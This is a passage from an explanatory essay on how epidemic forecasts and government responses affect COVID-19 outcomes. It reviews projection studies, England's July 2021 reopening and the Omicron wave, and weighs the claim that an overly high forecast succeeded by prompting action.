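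Record and Pershing also multiplied the forecast by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. If people responded fast enough, exaggerated forecasts lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. They ask whether it could be right to publish a more alarming forecast than the evidence supports. Their model makes this look more attractive than it is, because it assumes that avoiding contact has no drawbacks and that people believe every forecast, however wrong the last one was. Record and Pershing acknowledge that trust depends on a forecaster's record.

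### When a forecast can allow for its own effect

Suppose that 1,000 people will die in a certain week two months from now if nobody hears a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of F deaths changes the toll to

1,000 / (1 + F/250).

A forecast of 1,000 deaths turns out wrong because people react to it and only 200 die. A forecast of 200 is also wrong, because people then worry less and 556 die. But a forecast of 390 leads to 390 deaths, so it is correct.

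Such a forecast exists whenever a small change in the published number changes the outcome only slightly. In this example, a forecast of zero is too low and one of 1,000 is too high, so some number between them must be right.

A government that acts at a threshold can break this condition. Suppose ministers impose a lockdown only if the forecast is 500 deaths or more, and that 100 people die with a lockdown and 1,000 without one. Any published forecast would then be wrong, because forecasts of 500 or more would lead to 100 deaths and lower forecasts would lead to 1,000.

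A probability forecast may still be correct if the ministers are less predictable. If the chance of a lockdown always equals the published chance of 1,000 deaths, a published chance of 50% is correct. But the forecaster has to know how forecasts affect decisions, and hardly any data separate people's reaction to a forecast from their reaction to the deaths already in the news. A model fitted to past deaths partly accounts for both reactions, provided people keep paying as much attention to forecasts as before.

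The problem is smallest for short-term forecasts. A forecast of deaths two weeks ahead can hardly change the number of deaths, because most of the people who will die have already caught the virus. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a consortium that published only short-term forecasts, partly because forecasts influence policy. The consortium also found it hard to explain to non-experts how a forecast differs from a what-if exercise.

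### Guessing what governments will do

Governments also respond to rising cases and deaths, so a forecast several months ahead has to include their decisions. In *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) checked how well their group had anticipated those decisions when using Covasim, an agent-based model. Between June and August 2020, the group had projected infections and confirmed cases for 72 cities, provinces and other areas in ten countries. The projections covered 15 September to 31 October, when the drug company Janssen planned to start enrolling volunteers in a vaccine trial and needed places with many infections.

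The team simulated 100,000 agents for each place and ran five scenarios. In one, restrictions stayed as they were. In the other four, transmission rose by 10% or 20%, starting six or ten weeks after the data ended, to represent an easing of the rules. For places where cases were already rising again, the team modelled tighter restrictions instead. The projected range ran from the lowest to the highest of the five central results.

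Recorded cases fell within the projected range in only 27 of the 72 places. In 78% of the other 45, the projections were too low. In Paris, the model projected that between 0.41% and 0.52% of the population would test positive in 30 days, but 3.7% did.

Houdroge and colleagues then tested 17 possible reasons for success or failure, including poverty, temperature and household size. After adjustment, the only statistically significant one was whether the government had changed its restrictions in the direction the team assumed, within a month of the assumed date.

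| Policy assumption | Cases within range | Cases outside range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 26 |
| Wrong | 2 | 19 |

The odds of a projection succeeding were about 15 times as high when the team had guessed the government's policy correctly, though the 95% interval runs from 2 to 209. But even then, projections succeeded only 49% of the time, and 26 of the 45 failures were in places where the guess was correct. Unpredictable governments therefore explain some of the failures, but probably fewer than half. Houdroge and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour or health services had also changed, or that restrictions had a different effect from the one assumed.

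The team also assumed that the number of daily tests would stay constant, but the assumed number was within 25% of the true number in only 14 places. More tests find more cases, so an increase in testing could make a projection of confirmed cases too low even if the projected infections were right.

The ranges also varied in width. Projections made further ahead were more likely to succeed, probably because their ranges were wider. The data for New York ended on 7 July, so every modelled change had begun by 15 September. The projected number of new infections ran from 741 to 416,358, a range so wide that few outcomes would fall outside it. The data for Paris ended on 24 August, so the modelled changes could begin only on 5 October or 2 November, and the projection ended before the later date.

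### A rule for restrictions

A modeller can also write a rule for the government, like the one in IHME's model, which restored restrictions once deaths reached eight per million per day. To see what such a rule does, suppose that deaths start at two per million per day and double every two weeks. If restrictions return, infections at once start to halve every two weeks, and deaths follow three weeks later. Ignoring immunity, these are the two forecasts:

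| Week | Deaths per million per day, no change in policy | Deaths per million per day, restrictions return at eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 23 | 23 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 12 | 128 | 4 |

The rule makes no difference for seven weeks but a 32-fold difference by week 12. Because of the delay between infection and death, it does not stop deaths at eight.

A fixed trigger is crude because governments differ in how many deaths they tolerate. The same government may also tolerate more deaths once people are tired of restrictions, or may act on hospital admissions instead. But assuming that policy won't change is also a prediction about the government, and in a severe epidemic it is usually a worse one. A forecaster who doesn't know the trigger can try several and widen the forecast's range accordingly.

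Whether a model should predict government action also depends on who will use the forecast. A company choosing sites for a vaccine trial wants to know how many people will be infected, including the effect of anything the government does. A minister deciding whether to impose restrictions needs to know what would happen without them, so the forecast can't assume that the minister will act. British modellers mostly advised ministers, so they had good reason to hold policy fixed in each scenario, but this didn't require them to hold voluntary behaviour fixed as well.

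### England's reopening in July 2021

The UK government planned to remove England's last legal limits on social contact on 21 June 2021, but the more contagious Delta variant was spreading. SPI-M-O, the committee of modellers that advised SAGE, reported in its *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* of 9 June that all the models showed a large resurgence if the reopening went ahead. The government postponed it to 19 July.

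*Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions*, dated 7 July, combined scenarios from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Warwick. In the central scenarios, the government never reimposed restrictions and people did not respond to rising infections. Imperial and the London School assumed that contact would increase suddenly on 19 July. Warwick assumed that people would return to normal over periods of one to several months.

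In *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity* (2021), Keeling, Dyson and colleagues at Warwick stated that their model could not represent people changing their behaviour as they perceived more or less risk. They called behaviour after the reopening unquantifiable and chose seven possible patterns. The scenarios gave these peaks in daily hospital admissions for England:

| Assumption | Peak admissions a day (95% interval) |
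|---|---|
| Slowest return to normal | 668 (530 to 951) |
| Fairly abrupt return | 2,490 (1,270 to 4,760) |
| Abrupt return, less effective vaccines | 6,970 (3,660 to 12,600) |

Admissions then stayed between 500 and 1,000 a day from mid-July to mid-December, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021). The scenario with the slowest return was therefore about right, while the peak in the abrupt scenario was at least two and a half times too high. The two scenarios differed only in behaviour, so a wrong assumption about behaviour is enough to explain the abrupt scenario's error. The figure of 6,970 also reflects an assumption about vaccines that proved too pessimistic.

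The slow scenarios did not predict the course of the epidemic, though. Confirmed cases peaked on 15 July, four days before the reopening, and then fell sharply when every model had projected a rise. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021), written on 8 September, lists possible reasons: school holidays, warm weather, the end of the Euro 2020 football tournament, and the many people isolating after contact with a case.

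More cases led the health service's phone app to send more alerts, which kept more people at home. This feedback loop did not depend on fear. Newspapers called the mass isolation the "pingdemic", and it subsided after officials changed the app to alert fewer people.

Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, later estimated how cautious people had been by adjusting their model until it matched the epidemic. They found that people became more cautious quickly when restrictions began but relaxed slowly when restrictions ended, whereas their earlier models had assumed a sudden change each time. The estimate can also reflect errors elsewhere in the model, but it closely followed Google's data on workplaces and public transport in London, and less closely in the North West.

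Behaviour does not explain everything. Keeling and colleagues think the long plateau in admissions came from a balance between people gaining immunity, immunity fading and contacts slowly increasing. Hospitals also held fewer patients than expected from the number of admissions, because stays were slightly shorter. For the June projections, the vaccine assumptions mattered more. Warwick's default scenario overestimated admissions, but with more effective vaccines and the actual reopening date, the projected range contained the recorded figures until September.

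### Omicron in December 2021

The Omicron variant reached Britain in November 2021, and cases were soon doubling about every two days. On 8 December the government introduced "Plan B", which included working from home where possible and masks in most indoor public places. A week later, SPI-M-O estimated that without further restrictions, admissions in England would peak at between 3,000 and 10,000 a day and deaths at between 600 and 6,000.

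The scenarios assumed that people would behave as they had under similar measures in the past. SPI-M-O warned that voluntary changes in behaviour could make a big difference in either direction, but it did not include them in the range. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day around the new year, below the bottom of the range, and deaths stayed well below 600 a day.

Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, give four reasons why Omicron admissions stayed below the early projections:

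- **Severity.** An infection was about half as likely to lead to hospital as with Delta, which by itself would halve admissions.
- **Immunity.** Booster vaccinations rose from an average of about 286,000 a day in November to more than 850,000 at their peak in December.
- **Timing.** People passed on Omicron sooner after catching it. In a simple model, growth of 0.4 a day means that each case infects 3.8 others if people are infectious for seven days, but only 2.9 if they are infectious for a third less time. The faster virus runs out of susceptible people earlier, so its peak is lower.
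- **Behaviour.** Transmission fell from about 65% of its pre-pandemic level to about 35% during December, before allowing for immunity.

Keeling and Dyson call behaviour arguably the most important of the four. Warwick's projections of 23 December help to show why, because they already assumed that Omicron was half as severe as Delta. Projected admissions peaked at 13,600 a day with transmission at 68% of its pre-pandemic level, which the team thought comparable to Plan B, and at about 1,850 a day with transmission at 26%, as in a strict short lockdown. The later estimate of 35% is much closer to the lockdown scenario, although England had no lockdown.

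Behaviour's share of the gap is harder to estimate. When Keeling and Dyson removed the extra caution but kept their final estimates for the virus, the outbreak reached about 27,000. They give no unit, but they generally measure outbreaks by daily admissions at the peak, and on that measure the effect of behaviour would be more than tenfold. The effect is much smaller in their simple SIR model, where the peak is 4.4% of the population infected each day if growth is 0.4 a day and 1.9% if growth is 0.2. That difference in growth is roughly the slowdown they saw in mid-December. Behaviour therefore probably cut the peak by at least half, but the tenfold figure depends heavily on the more complex model.

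Fear was only one reason for this change in behaviour. Schools and many workplaces closed for Christmas, Plan B was in force, and people tested themselves more often before visiting vulnerable relatives. Surveys recorded fewer contacts over Christmas and more testing and mask-wearing, so the change was not just an assumption added to make the model fit.

Deaths depended more on the virus and the vaccines. During the Omicron wave, SPI-M-O noted that far fewer care home residents with COVID-19 were dying than in earlier waves, and thought this was very likely because Omicron was less severe and the vaccines were effective.

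Omicron also shows why a warning can matter more than current data. If people go to hospital ten days after infection and cases double every two days, infections grow 32-fold before the first admissions appear. A population that waited for hospitals to fill would react far too late, as SPI-M-O pointed out at the time. To react in time, people had to respond to case counts, news from South Africa or the forecasts themselves.

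### Whether a wrong forecast can be a success

When a forecast proves too high, modellers sometimes defend it by arguing that it prompted the action that prevented the disaster. Adiga and colleagues point out that a dire prediction can change behaviour enough to reduce infections. *Performative paternalism* notes that although people usually judge a model by how well it predicts, a prediction that leads to effective measures can look like a bad one.

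A forecast can prompt action that changes the outcome. *The importance of investing in data, models, experiments, team science* gives the example of Belgium, where projections of hospital admissions helped determine when the government imposed restrictions, and fewer people then went to hospital than in the scenarios without restrictions. But a lower toll does not by itself show that the forecast was responsible. When Britain and the United States acted in March 2020, Imperial's projections had just appeared, but the epidemic was also plainly spreading.

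A convincing case needs evidence that decision-makers used the forecast and that contacts fell after they received it. It also needs an advance projection for the policy they chose that turned out to be about right. Without that projection, we can't rule out that the original forecast would have been far too high even if nobody had reacted to it.

The delay to England's reopening comes fairly close. The June modelling warned specifically about reopening on 21 June, the government waited, and another four million vaccinations took place by 5 July. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* also reported that a month's delay would greatly reduce the third wave. But when SPI-M-O lowered its projections in July, it gave two reasons besides the delay: vaccines worked better against Delta than it had centrally assumed in June, and people had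 mixed less than expected since May. The delay had not caused either, and nobody can check the original warning directly because England did not reopen on 21 June.

The fall in cases that July is a much weaker example. The modellers' reports went to the government in the second week of July and became public on 12 July, three days before cases peaked. People usually test positive several days after infection, so infections had probably begun to fall before the public could read the projections. Similarly, Omicron's growth slowed in all seven English regions around 13 December, two days before SPI-M-O finished its statement and five days before it appeared. An earlier London School projection, dated 11 December, could have had some influence, as could the news in general.

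Some errors cannot be explained by people or governments reacting to the forecasts. Omicron was milder than Delta regardless of what modellers published. The Swedish projection of 96,000 deaths was for a policy that the government largely kept. Most of the inaccurate projections in Houdroge and colleagues' study were too low, whereas a warning that frightened people into caution would have turned out too high. The low projections are also unlikely to have made the public careless, because they were meant to help a company choose trial sites.

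Modellers can test the defence by rerunning the original model with the actual policies and contact rates. If it then gives about the right number of deaths, changed behaviour is a good explanation for the forecast's error, but the test doesn't show whether the forecast helped cause that change. If the estimate is still far too high, the model's assumptions about the virus or immunity were probably wrong. The contact data must come from a source independent of the death counts, such as surveys.
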